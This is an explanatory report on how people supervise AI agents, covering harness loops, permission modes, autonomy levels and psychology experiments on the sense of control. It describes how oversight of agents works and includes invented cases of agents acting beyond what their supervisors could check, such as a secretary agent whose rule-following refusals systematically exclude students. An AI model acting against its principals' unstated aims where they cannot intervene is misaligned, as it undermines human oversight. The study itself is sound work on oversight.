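# Why people who supervise AI agents can feel out of control, and how much agent behaviour they can check

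## What it means to supervise an agent without making its decisions

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as editing files, sending messages or placing orders, and uses an AI model to choose them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines agents as compound software systems that contain one or more AI models and operate and take actions within an environment. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and leaves the person to act on the answer, an agent takes the action itself.

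Many people who use agents have therefore stopped doing the work and started overseeing it. They set a goal, the agent makes the individual decisions, and they watch and may step in. We call this arrangement supervisory autonomy. Under it, supervisors can feel that they have lost control even while the agent does exactly what they told it to do. Whether they are mistaken depends on what they could have changed and how much of the agent's behaviour anyone had time to look at.

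### From one instruction to many actions

Most current agents are built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model cannot open a file or send an email on its own. Other software, which engineers call the harness, has to call the model, pass it information and carry out the actions it selects. Anthropic's glossary for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

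*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When a person types a request, the harness assembles a long prompt containing general instructions, a list of available tools, a note on what the agent may touch and, at the end, the request itself. It sends the prompt to the model, which outputs either a final message to the person or a request for a tool call, a specific operation for the harness to perform, such as running a command and reporting the result. The harness performs the operation, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. This repeats, and control returns to the person only when the model produces a message without a tool call. Bolin notes that a single turn could include hundreds of tool calls.

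Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* breaks the request "fix the failing tests" into six likely steps: run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read those files, edit them, and run the tests again. Over successive calls, the agent chooses which files to open and what to change. Each step depends on the result of the one before, so the person making the request could hardly have listed these decisions in advance.

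### Where a person can enter

A person can influence an agent's run before an action, during the run, or afterwards. Claude Code allows all three, with limits. Beforehand, the person writes instructions and picks a permission mode. In manual mode, the harness requires approval before file edits and operating system commands. In plan mode, the agent proposes a plan and leaves the source files alone until the person approves it. In auto mode, a separate model screens most actions and blocks the risky ones, so the person gets few approval requests. From version 2.1.283 on, interactive terminal sessions start in auto mode, so unless the user changes the setting, software rather than a person screens most actions before they happen. Anthropic also warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may get lost when the conversation grows too long for the model to take in and the harness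 condenses it into a summary.

During the run, pressing Escape stops the agent at once and cancels the tool call in progress. The person can also type a correction without stopping the agent, and the model receives it when the current tool calls finish. Both options depend on someone noticing a problem. Afterwards, the person can read the stored record and restore files from copies that the harness made before editing them. This restores only files and does not undo actions such as changing a remote database or publishing a release, so the person can usefully step in only before those actions are complete.

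### Supervisory control

Engineers worked with this arrangement in power stations, aircraft and ships long before language models existed. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) call it supervisory control in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*. One or more people set the initial conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer runs the process through its own sensors and machinery. The name comes from an analogy with a boss whose staff turn general directives into detailed actions and report back in summary. The supervisor repeatedly plans, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes where necessary and learns from the experience to plan better. Sheridan and Hennessy accepted that a supervisor cannot be aware of everything at once, because the system is complex and acts partly by itself.

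In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) apply the cycle to AI agents, with planning and instructing before the run, monitoring and intervening during it, and learning after it. They argue that the difficulty lies in the run itself, because a person who checks every action as it happens takes away the independence that made the agent worth having. Supervision therefore has to rely more on instructions beforehand and inspection afterwards. This argument is conceptual, and it is weaker where only a few actions have serious consequences and a person can reserve those for approval. But someone has to identify those actions, and Feng and colleagues caution that it may be hard for an agent to do so reliably.

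Baum and colleagues explain that the analogy with managing staff also has a limit. Employees absorb much of what an organisation cares about without anyone writing it down, and a manager can ask whether they understand why something matters and correct them in conversation. Neither is reliable with an AI agent, so the supervisor has to put into words much that a human subordinate would already know.

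### The point at which the human stops deciding

Developers decide how much an agent leaves for the person to do. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. They treat it as separate from capability, so a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. They distinguish five levels of autonomy by the role the user plays.

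| User's role | What the agent does | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps on request; may suggest actions but waits for approval | Plan and direct the whole work |
| Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Edit the plan and the results directly; take over the agent's work at any time |
| Consultant | Plans and works over long stretches, asking for advice | Pause the agent, comment, request changes; perhaps no means of taking over |
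| Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or an action that needs consent | Supply what is missing; accept or reject |
| Observer | Makes all decisions and finds ways round obstacles | Read the activity log; shut everything off |

The human stops making the decisions when their role changes from collaborator to consultant. Feng and colleagues follow one request through all five levels, in which a user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. As a collaborator, the user edits the agent's plan herself and keeps the data analysis for herself. If the agent gets stuck in a search loop or cites papers that do not exist, she takes over the work. As a consultant, she tells the agent that she wants no quantitative analysis yet, and the agent produces a new plan. The two plans might be identical, but as a consultant she only contributes a preference,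 which the agent considers along with other inputs when it decides.

The approver does make a decision, but a narrow one. In the same example, the agent chooses a casual report in bullet points and asks the user to confirm the format, whereas it might ask a consultant an open question about what the report should achieve. If the approver rejects the format, the agent offers others to choose from. Supervisory autonomy covers the consultant, the approver and the observer, who can intervene only by ending the run.

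### Compliance, effective control and experienced control

Someone who asks whether an agent is "under control" may have any of three different things in mind.

Compliance means that the agent's actions stay within the instructions and rules people gave it, which may fall short of what they wanted. Baum and colleagues imagine a secretary agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. It has a good reason for every meeting it declines, such as a taken slot, an unfamiliar person or a marginal topic. Over a week, however, the refusals fall disproportionately on students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The research leader takes mentoring seriously and would reject this pattern if she saw it.

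Effective control is the human's actual ability to change what the agent does, in time for it to matter. It can be missing because there is no mechanism for intervening or because the mechanism works too slowly. It can also be partial, as when an observer with only an off-switch can stop the agent but can't choose its next action.

Experienced control is a person's sense of being in control, whether or not it is accurate. Psychologists study a related sense, that of having caused something, and distinguish the immediate feeling from the judgement people form afterwards. Engineers have long known that automation can weaken the sense of control. Sheridan's short, undated note *Automation* lists loss of worker control as a component of alienation, along with a user's sense of not being productive.

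Three invented cases show how one of these can be present without another. In the first, a wholesaler tells an agent to remind every customer whose invoice is more than thirty days overdue. At three in the morning, the agent sends four hundred reminders in under a minute, all in the agreed wording and to customers who owe money. The agent complied completely, but nobody could have stopped it, because the staff were asleep and an alarm would have woken them only after the last message had gone.

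A depot manager's agent keeps rearranging the next day's delivery schedule, which takes effect at six in the evening. Until then she can change any line or halt the agent with one key, and she has done both before. But the agent keeps moving lines on her screen without asking her, so she feels that she has lost control of the schedule. She has very little experienced control, even though she has all the effective control she needs.

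The last case adapts an example from Sheridan and Hennessy. In their simplest instance of supervisory control, a lift operator sees a passenger coming and presses "door open" to override the automatic closing. Suppose instead that the button's wire has come loose, and that a sensor reopens the doors whenever somebody steps between them. For months, the operator presses the button, the doors open and the passenger gets in. He feels in charge of the doors but has no influence on them. He is also unlikely to find out because, as Sheridan and Hennessy observe, a supervisor always sees and acts through the computer. A user could make the same mistake with a pause button for agents if the agents happened to pause by themselves after each batch of work.

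Evidence about one of the three therefore can't replace evidence about another. A log that contains only permitted actions doesn't show whether anyone could have prevented them, and supervisors may say in a survey that they are satisfied even if their controls don't work.

### Ten agents and one supervisor

The numbers from here on come from the same invented example. One supervisor oversees ten agents that handle refund requests for an online shop. Each agent makes two decisions a minute, choosing each time whether to pay, refuse, ask for a photograph or pass the case to a colleague. Together the ten agents make 20 decisions a minute, or 1,200 an hour and 9,600 in an eight-hour day. To check one decision, the supervisor has to open the case, read the information the agent had and judge the choice. This takes her 30 seconds, and in that time the agent makes another decision.

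Compliance depends on whether each of the 9,600 decisions followed the shop's refund rules. The supervisor's effective control depends on whether she could have changed a given decision before the money left, and her experienced control depends on how the day felt to her. Review coverage, the share of decisions she looks at, is a separate measure that depends on how much time she has.

For simplicity, the example assumes that its agents work at a constant pace and that every decision takes equally long to check. The pace of 120 decisions an hour for each agent is plausible. The secretary agent that Baum and colleagues imagine handles dozens of items an hour, and a coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls before its user has a turn. In 1984, Sheridan and Hennessy already described having one person look after many automatic systems as a proven principle of organisation. They also conjectured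 that a wider span of control makes losing control more likely, unless the subordinate systems can interpret general commands for themselves.

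## How the sense of control arises and why giving instructions weakens it

How much in control people feel depends largely on what psychologists call the sense of agency, the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the outside world. The feeling of agency, the immediate sense of having caused something, normally stays in the background, so a person who switches on a lamp does not wonder who did it. This feeling can differ from the judgement of agency, the belief a person forms afterwards about who caused the event, and several experiments suggest that this happens when people give instructions instead of acting themselves.

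### From intention to result

The comparator model, the dominant account of the sense of control in recent decades, starts from how the brain controls movement. For example, a driver decides to turn the wheel slightly to the left. As her brain prepares the command to her muscles, it also predicts what she will see and feel if the movement goes to plan. When she turns the wheel, her brain compares the incoming sensations with the prediction. If they match, she feels that she turned the car. If the car responds late or swings too far, the feeling weakens, which is usually when she notices it.

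Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022), in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, describe a chain from intention to action to effect and review evidence that disrupting either link reduces the sense of agency. A longer delay between action and effect weakens it. Making an action easier to choose strengthens it, as in experiments where people reported more control when a prompt, flashed too briefly for them to notice, favoured the key they then pressed.

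Someone who gives an instruction sends no command to her muscles for the action that follows, so her brain has no detailed sensory prediction to check. In *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019) accept that the comparator model explains the sense of control over one's own body, but they think it can't fully explain the sense of control over external events. They suggest that a driver who shares control with software makes the comparison at a higher level, between what the car does and what she intended. They cite an experiment by Wegner, Sparrow and Winerman in which a participant kept her arms at her sides while someone behind her reached forward through the sleeves of her smock. Participants who heard each movement announced in advance reported some control over the other person's arms. Apparently, a match between thought and event can produce some sense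 of agency even when the person doesn't move.

### Wegner's three cues

The psychologist Daniel Wegner argued that people infer their own agency from three cues: the thought comes shortly before the event (priority), it matches the event (consistency), and no other cause is visible (exclusivity). *Action and perception in social contexts* (Pfister, Obhi and colleagues, 2014) describes how Wegner and Wheatley tested this idea. Two people moved one computer mouse together, and either could stop the cursor. Participants who had just heard the name of the object the cursor stopped on tended to report that they had stopped it, even when their partner had.

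An AI agent weakens all three cues. Suppose the supervisor of the ten refund agents tells them at nine o'clock to settle requests under the shop's rules, and at twenty to twelve one of them refuses a claim for a cracked kettle. She set the goal more than two and a half hours before the refusal, but Wegner's account requires the intention to form just before the action. The refusal fits her goal, but it doesn't match a specific thought, because she had not thought about the kettle. The third cue disappears because she knows that the agent made the decision. If the agent had asked for her approval, she would have had a timely and matching thought, but the agent would still have been a visible second cause.

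### Measuring the feeling through time

When people say whether they felt in control, they are reporting a judgement. To measure the feeling itself, many researchers use intentional binding, an effect that Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras reported in 2002. People perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they really were.

In the original method, a participant watches a clock hand that circles once every 2.56 seconds. In some trials she either presses a key or hears a tone, and reports where the hand was at that moment. In others, her keypress causes the tone a quarter of a second later. She then reports the press as later, and the tone as earlier, than when each happened alone. The two reported times do not move closer together when the movement is involuntary, such as a finger twitch caused by a magnetic pulse to the brain.

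The experiments below use a simpler version called interval estimation, in which the participant states how long the gap lasted. In an invented example, she might estimate a 500-millisecond gap at 430 milliseconds after pressing a key herself and at 490 after an involuntary twitch. The 60-millisecond difference is the binding. People vary in how they judge short times, so researchers average many trials and compare conditions. This method does not show whether the perceived time of the action or of the effect has shifted, but it suits tasks in which people have no time to watch a clock.

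Marc Buehner objects that binding may have little to do with agency. His 2012 paper attributes the effect to causation rather than intentional action. If people perceive any cause and its effect as closer together in time, a short estimate of the interval shows only that they took the keypress to be the cause of the tone. Wen and colleagues accept that binding may reflect how causal relations influence time perception, and they note that studies disagree on whether it matches the agency people report. In *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, participants acted alone, with a computer or with another person. Binding did not differ overall between the three conditions, and it was associated with reported agency only in the human pairs.

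Defenders reply that binding changes with a person's freedom to choose, even when the same events occur in the same order. Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, had volunteers take turns as a commander, an agent who carried out orders and a "victim" who received mild but painful electric shocks. In their second experiment, the commander's instruction appeared on the agent's screen, the agent pressed a key, and a tone followed. Agents estimated the gap between keypress and tone at 372 milliseconds on average when they could ignore the instruction and 413 when they had to obey, although their keypress caused the tone in both conditions. A critic could still say that agents under orders saw the commander as the real cause.

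The dispute is unresolved, but even if binding reflects only perceived causation, its absence would suggest that people do not spontaneously see their instruction as the cause of the result. That would itself be a loss of experienced control for supervisors.

### Taking over a task step by step

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used interval estimation to test how the sense of control changes as software takes over more of a task. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory, none experienced at controlling aircraft, watched a simulated aircraft follow its flight path. When another aircraft got in the way, the participant or the software had to choose a new heading, enter it with a scroll wheel and engage it with a button. After a delay of 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds, a message reported whether the manoeuvre had resolved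 the conflict. Participants estimated that delay and, after each block of nine trials, rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

| Level of automation | What the software did | What the participant did | Estimated delay | Causation rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Detected the conflict | Chose, entered and engaged the heading | Shortest | Highest |
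| Automatic decision | Detected the conflict and chose the heading | Entered and engaged it | Longer | Lower |
| Automatic decision and entry | Detected the conflict, chose the heading and entered it | Engaged it | Longer again | Lower again |
| Full automatic control | Did everything | Watched | Longest | Lowest |

Each step towards full automation lengthened participants' estimates, which means less binding, and lowered their ratings. In the first three conditions, participants pressed the same button at the same point in the sequence, but their sense of agency fell when the software chose the heading and fell further when the software also entered the heading. Someone who only approves an agent's proposals is in a similar position to a participant who only pressed the engagement button.

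The experiment was small, and automation had no significant effect on the estimates at the shortest delay. Participants in the fully automatic condition had no keypress to judge from, so they timed the delay from a green light and a sound. Berberian and colleagues also report an average correlation of −0.84 between the two measures within each person. But each correlation rests on only four points, and two series that move steadily in opposite directions over four points will nearly always correlate strongly. The ratings may also partly reflect a habit that Wen and colleagues describe, in which people who notice that conditions differ tend to rate them differently even if the conditions feel the same.

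Pagliari and colleagues report a similar loss in a driving simulator, where drivers felt less agency with assistance than when they drove manually. But they also review cases in which assistance increased the sense of agency. In one, people steered a dot that responded late to their keys, and they felt more agency when a program ignored their wrong commands, even though fewer of their commands took effect. In a later, similar experiment, the increase persisted even after the researchers told people about the help. Good results can therefore make up for some lost control. The kind of help also matters. In another study, a system that adjusted people's path preserved their sense of agency, while one that steered towards the goal for them strongly weakened it.

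People can also feel control that they do not have. In *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, Nakashima and Kumada (2022) asked 24 volunteers to press a key to stop a moving circle near a target. They told the volunteers that software would often stop the circle regardless of the keypress, and it did so in 90 of every 105 trials. On a scale from 0 to 10, people rated their agency for stopping the circle at 5.82 in those trials, compared with 6.80 when the key did stop it. If the circle flashed white at the moment of the keypress, the rating rose to 6.08, although the flash was unrelated to stopping. That rise is small, but even real control raised the rating by only about one point.

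### People who command other people

An agent that receives a goal and works out the steps is more like a subordinate than an autopilot. Pfister and colleagues studied the simplest form of this relationship. A leader pressed a key whenever she liked, a tone followed, and a follower pressed a second key as soon as possible after hearing it. In their second experiment, with usable data from 23 people, the follower's key produced another tone. Leaders gave shorter estimates than followers for both the gap before the first tone and the gap between that tone and the follower's keypress. The two groups' estimates hardly differed for the gap before the final tone. Leaders apparently felt some agency over the follower's keypress, but the method detected none over the tone it produced.

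Pfister and colleagues offer several possible reasons: the leader knew that the follower had caused the final tone, the tone came late, and other events came in between. However, the evidence that the final tone differed from the earlier events is weak. If there were no real difference, the probability of a result at least this large would be .094 (the p-value), and researchers usually require less than .05. The leader also chose only when to start, not what should happen.

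Caspar and colleagues gave their commanders a real choice. In the first of their two experiments, with data from 35 women, the agent earned five cents for each shock she gave the victim. In one condition, she decided for herself while the commander watched. In the other, the commander decided, gave the order aloud and also earned five cents. Both then estimated the time between the agent's keypress and the tone. Agents put it at 437 milliseconds when they chose and 487 when they obeyed. Commanders put it at 477 when they gave the orders and 475 when they watched, so making the decision gave them no more binding than watching.

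The same women rated their responsibility at 89 per cent as free agents, 81.5 per cent as commanders and 41 per cent when they obeyed. The commanders' rating was not reliably lower than the free agents'. Caspar and colleagues suspect that commanders reported the responsibility they knew they ought to feel. But the commanders had decided whether the victim received a shock, so they may have judged their responsibility correctly.

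In the second experiment, commanders gave their orders by pressing a key, because speaking instead of moving a hand might have suppressed the effect. Their estimates again did not differ between conditions, but their responsibility ratings fell from 90 per cent when the agent had to obey to 42 per cent when it was free to disobey. The agent that was free to disobey is closer to an AI agent with discretion, but commanders in that condition also earned nothing from the shocks, which may explain part of the drop.

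Replacing the subordinate with a machine seems to make little difference. Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022), in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, had people send orders to another person or to a robot without human features. They decided some orders themselves and only passed on others from the experimenter. Their sense of agency did not differ between the orders they decided and those they passed on, whether the person or the robot carried them out.

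### Giving a command to a computer

*Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, October 2026) adapted the experiment of Pfister and colleagues by putting a computer in the follower's place. It reports two online studies. In the first, which analysed data from 35 people, participants pressed either an arrow key to choose a direction or the space bar to have the computer pick one at random. The keypress caused a beep, then a synthetic voice said the direction ("up", "down", "left" or "right") and a square moved that way.

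Participants underestimated the gap between keypress and beep, which indicates binding. They judged the gap before the voice about correctly and overestimated the gap before the square moved. Giving a specific command made no difference. Didion and colleagues saw two weaknesses in this design. The beep separated the command from the computer's response, and nothing depended on where the square went.

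The second study removed the beep and added a game. Fifty people took part, and the researchers analysed data from 47. A ghost-shaped character could move left or right, winning ten points on one side and losing ten on the other. The participant pressed a key, the voice said "left" or "right" 300 to 700 milliseconds later, and the character moved after a further 200 to 600 milliseconds. As before, the arrow keys gave a specific command and the space bar left the direction to chance. In each trial, participants estimated the length of one of the two gaps. After every 18 trials, they rated from 0 to 4 how much they felt they had caused the character to move.

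The estimates showed binding for the computer's response but no sign of it for the final outcome. Participants judged the gap between keypress and voice about 42 milliseconds too short (p = .006) and the gap between voice and movement about 31 milliseconds too long (p = .059). The second result is close to the significance threshold, but binding would have made the gap seem shorter, so the result gives no reason to expect that a larger sample would have revealed binding. Again, the specificity of the command had no effect on the estimates.

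In their ratings, people who had chosen the direction mostly said they had caused the movement. When the computer had chosen at random, they mostly said they had not, whether they won or lost points. They had pressed the key that started the sequence in every case, so their judgement depended on who chose the direction. Didion and colleagues recount that Obhi and Hall had earlier found a similar split when people shared a task with a computer. Those participants did not show the binding found between two people, but they judged that they had caused the outcome when the researchers told them they had.

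The absence of binding is less certain than the difference in ratings. Didion and colleagues corrected the estimates with a regression on the true length of the gaps. In a standard regression, the remaining errors average zero over all trials, so if one gap comes out short, another tends to come out long. The data therefore support the claim that binding was weaker for the movement than for the voice more firmly than the claim that the movement had none. However, the uncorrected errors in the first study followed a similar pattern. The second gap also began with the computer's voice, not the participant's keypress. Neither study included a condition in which the key moved the object directly, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from having an intermediary and how much from the later position in the sequence.

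The study has wider limits too. Participants worked unsupervised at home, and the researchers could not check whether they followed the instructions about headphones and quiet surroundings. The game was simple, and only a few points were at stake. Most importantly, the computer ran a script that repeated a direction or drew one at random, whereas an AI agent selects actions that its user may not have thought of. Didion and colleagues caution that the results may not extend to personal agents or to autonomous command and control systems.

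A survey about household robots is consistent with the ratings. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) described four robots to 21 people, mostly young women at an American university, and asked how much agency they would feel with each. The robot that the user steered by remote control scored highest on a five-point scale. Compared with that robot, one that acted autonomously on the user's programming scored 0.87 points lower, one that acted autonomously on its manufacturer's programming scored about 1.9 points lower, and one steered by an outside operator scored 2 points lower.

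Specifying the behaviour in advance thus seemed to preserve much of the sense of agency. But Yang and colleagues told participants that they could take over the robot they had programmed if they disliked its behaviour, so part of that robot's advantage may come from effective control. The robots were also hypothetical. Commercial AI agents fall somewhere between the first two cases, because the user writes the instructions while a company trains the model that interprets them.

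### One goal and a thousand decisions

Applying these experiments' results to the refund supervisor is an extrapolation. She gives one goal, and her ten agents then make a thousand decisions in fifty minutes. The chains in the experiments had at most three links and ended within seconds, and most participants acted again in every trial.

If they do carry over, she should have little immediate feeling of having caused any particular refund. She gave her instruction long before it, did not predict the individual result, and left the agent to deal with the customer. Watching the decisions appear on a screen should not help much, since the participants who only watched the aircraft reported the least agency. Her considered judgement should depend on how specific her instruction was. She will probably accept that she caused the refusals if she told the agents to refuse every claim more than sixty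 days old, but if she told them to be fair to customers, the refusal of the kettle claim will probably seem to be the agent's doing.

People felt more agency when assistance improved their results, so a supervisor whose agents perform well might feel more in control than this prediction suggests. Intentional binding can't test this, because changes in the sense of agency no longer show up in time estimates once an effect comes more than about four seconds after the action. Researchers would have to rely on ratings, and the answer might depend on what they asked about. The supervisor might judge that she caused the day's overall result, because she set out to clear the backlog and it is now clear, but disown most of the individual decisions.

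## Why compliant behaviour does not by itself restore the sense of control

An instruction usually leaves many decisions open. Suppose the refund supervisor tells her agents to clear a backlog by Friday under the shop's rules. The agents still have to make twelve choices, such as which requests to take first, what proof to ask for and how to word a refusal, and the rules permit three options for each. If the options can be combined freely, 3¹² = 531,441 courses of action comply with her instruction, and the agents decide which one to take.

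She may still have contributed a great deal. If each choice had ten possible options before the rules excluded seven, the agents could have acted in a trillion ways, and her instruction left only about one in 1.9 million of them. But it did not select among the 531,441 that remained. If she preferred one particular permitted option for each choice, agents that picked at random among the permitted options would match her preference on four of the twelve choices on average. Agents that guessed her preference correctly nine times in ten would match it on all twelve choices only about 28 per cent of the time (0.9¹²).

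She can reduce the number of compliant courses of action by settling more of the choices herself. Each choice she settles divides that number by three, so 6,561 remain after four. But she can only settle choices she foresees, and if she settles all twelve, she is making all the decisions herself again.

This arithmetic shows how much someone else can decide while complying fully. It doesn't explain why that feels like a loss of control, since few people mind which of three similar envelopes a clerk uses. People may value deciding for its own sake, or they may want at least some power to change the result. Control also requires that the result would have been different if they had wanted it to be, and they may be reacting to the absence of that condition.

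### What users say about choices made for them

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked people about this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, a study of agents that operate a computer through its screen, clicking buttons and filling in forms as a person would. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's agent Operator doing eight others. The tasks took place on imitation shopping, social media and video sites, each with one design feature meant to manipulate users. Participants could pause a recording, let it run to signal approval, or skip the task to signal disagreement.

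Most participants were happy to hand over procedural work, such as typing in personal details or finding a setting, but wanted to make important decisions themselves, especially those about money. Operator asked for confirmation before sensitive actions such as placing an order, but participants were still frustrated when it picked one of several valid options without consulting them. One wanted to see the top three choices and decide between them. Another accepted the agent's choice of bin bags, then went back to the site, suspected that the bags were too small and said they would not have chosen them. Thirteen participants said they had to guess why the agent made the choices it did.

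These complaints are about choices that the instructions left open, and better results did not prevent them. People avoided the manipulative feature more often when overseeing the agent than when working alone in ten of the sixteen tasks, and less often in two, going by the rates that Tang and colleagues report for each task. However, the complaints come from interviews, and participants did not rate their sense of control. Participants also could not redirect a recording, so those who felt they had little control were right.

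### Deciding for its own sake

A person may hold on to a decision because they expect to decide better than anyone else would. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) tests whether people also value the right to decide for its own sake, which requires separating that right from its practical benefits.

In the experiment, one person in each pair held the right to choose a project and how much effort to put into it. She could keep this right or hand it to a partner whose interests partly differed from hers. More effort made the project more likely to succeed, so either choice amounted to a gamble for money. She stated the minimum effort she would require from her partner to hand over the decision. At that level of effort, keeping the right and handing it over were equally attractive to her. Later, she put a cash value on each of the same two gambles when neither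 involved a decision.

Suppose she values the gamble from delegating at 115 and the gamble from deciding herself at 100 (the figures are invented). She had valued the two equally when the second gamble came with the right to decide, so that right must have been worth 15 to her. Bartling and colleagues found that the large majority of their subjects valued decision rights beyond their practical benefit.

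The refund supervisor might therefore miss making decisions even if her agents decide as well as she would. But the experiment measured what people would give up to keep a decision, and someone can want to decide without feeling out of control when another person does. The participants also faced a few decisions with money at stake, and hardly anyone would want to make 9,600 refund decisions a day. The preference probably matters most for the few open choices a supervisor cares about. Making a decision also doesn't necessarily restore the immediate feeling of agency. The commanders who chose whether to order a shock showed no more binding than those who only watched.

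### A little power over the result

People may not need to make the whole decision. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, studied why people reject forecasting software after learning that it makes mistakes, even when it outperforms them. In their first study, 288 people used nine facts about each of 20 school students to predict how the students had ranked on a maths test, and could earn up to five dollars for accuracy. They could get help from a statistical model, but the researchers told them that its estimates were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

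One group had to choose between using only the model's forecasts and using only their own. Two other groups made a similar choice, but if they chose the model, one group could shift each of its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and the other could overrule it on 10 of the 20 students. The last group saw every forecast and could use it as they liked, without having to make this choice.

People were considerably more likely to choose the model when they could modify its forecasts, and they predicted more accurately as a result. In the second study, how much they could adjust the forecasts made little difference to their choices. In the third, people were about as satisfied with limited adjustments as with unlimited ones, and those who could adjust the forecasts thought better of the model. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the outcome, but not necessarily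 greater control. A supplementary study found the same preference when the forecasts came from another participant who was not an expert, so the effect is not specific to machines.

Some participants may have wanted to adjust the forecasts only because they expected to correct errors. Earlier research cited in the paper found that such adjustments often make forecasts worse, but participants could still have hoped to improve them. In addition, the studies measured acceptance and satisfaction, which are not the same as feeling in control.

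If the result does carry over to agents, letting a shop's supervisor edit the greeting in each refund email might make her accept the agents more readily, even though she would have no more influence over who gets a refund.

### If the supervisor had wanted something else

A person can get what she wants from an agent without having control over it. For example, two hypothetical agents might both pay a shop's refunds as vouchers all week. The shop's rules also allow card payments, but the supervisor prefers vouchers. If she had asked for card payments on Wednesday, the first agent would have switched at once, while the second would have carried on with vouchers because it reads new instructions only on Mondays. The two agents' logs are identical, but on Wednesday she had effective control over only the first.

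The philosopher Philip Pettit similarly argues that people are politically free when nobody has the power to interfere in their choices at will, a condition he calls non-domination. On this account, a slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. The slave also cannot become free by learning to want only what the master allows, because freedom requires that he could still choose other options if his preferences changed.

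Pettit's theory is about power between people, and an AI agent probably doesn't have a will of its own in the sense he means. The company that can change the model or its default settings without asking more closely resembles the master. But his reasoning still explains why a week of acceptable results might not reassure a supervisor. She wants to know whether the results depended on her wishes or only happened to agree with them.

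Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed a related account of when autonomous weapons and other machines are under meaningful human control, which they think is possible even if nobody operates the machine directly. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) summarises their two conditions. Under the tracking condition, the system's behaviour must follow the reasons of the relevant humans. Under the tracing condition, responsibility for that behaviour must be traceable to at least one human.

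*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) identifies John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's work on moral responsibility as the philosophical basis. Fischer and Ravizza argued that a person is responsible for an action if it came from a decision process that recognises and responds to reasons, and that is the person's own. The tracking condition extends the first requirement to machines, so that if there had been a strong reason to act differently, the system should have done so.

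An agent can follow its instructions and still fail this condition, as the secretary agent did when its refusals took no account of the research leader's commitment to mentoring. The second voucher agent fails it from Tuesday to Sunday, because it would ignore any new reason its supervisor gave. A system can also track the reasons of people other than its supervisor. George and colleagues note that an automated car might respond more to the aims of regulators or its manufacturer than to those of the driver. That driver could rightly feel that she has little control, even though the car is under meaningful human control.

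These accounts describe what control or responsibility requires, but the forecasting studies suggest that people's feelings follow them only loosely. If participants had cared mainly about how much they could have changed, a larger permitted adjustment should have attracted them more than a small one.

### Measured behaviour and felt control at the wheel

George and colleagues compared drivers' behaviour with how much control they felt. Twenty-four people drove in a simulator with a virtual reality headset and a steering wheel that could push back. Software fixed the speed at 50 kilometres an hour and helped them steer while they overtook slower traffic. In every automated trial, it also steered without warning towards a motorcyclist, and the car would hit him unless the driver intervened.

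The drivers used two kinds of automation, with four trials of each. In shared control, the driver and the software both applied force to the wheel throughout. In traded control, a firm enough push from the driver switched off the software's steering, which returned gradually once the driver had relaxed for more than a second. After each trial, drivers rated statements from 1 to 10, including that they had sufficient control and that the car had understood their intentions.

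The researchers had predicted fifteen links between these ratings and measured behaviour, and the data confirmed one. The more the driver and the software pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them (p = .001). None of the five predictions about sufficient control held. Drivers who reacted more slowly to the software's error reported more control (p = .014), the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

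George and colleagues suggest that this happens because a late reaction requires a larger correction, which may feel more like being in control. If they are right, drivers can feel more in control because they came closer to an accident. Complacency could also explain this, if people who felt in control paid less attention, but it doesn't fit the finding that shared control produced both quicker reactions and higher ratings of control than traded control.

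The drivers' ratings of feeling understood were also partly misleading, because the software followed a prerecorded path and never adapted to anyone. When it happened to steer as a driver intended, the driver could feel that it was responding to them. A supervisor who likes vouchers is in the same position if the agent would have sent them anyway.

The sample was small and came from a single university, and George and colleagues treat their results as preliminary. With fifteen tests at the usual threshold of .05, chance alone would produce 0.75 significant results on average, so the link between slow reactions and control could well be due to chance. The result about conflicting forces is stronger. Small samples also miss real links, so the failed predictions don't show that feeling and behaviour are unrelated. Reaction times and steering forces measure what drivers did, whereas effective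 control depends on what they could have done. When the researchers asked them directly, drivers said that being able to override the car easily gave them a sense of control, and that forces against their intentions took it away.

### Control as reaching one's goals

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals that would not come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. Under this definition, a supervisor may lose nothing when an agent chooses for her, although this report has so far assumed that she loses something. A school teacher or a governing party can be in control in this sense without physically directing anyone. Controlling things is also not enough to be in control, because a farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook will still go hungry.

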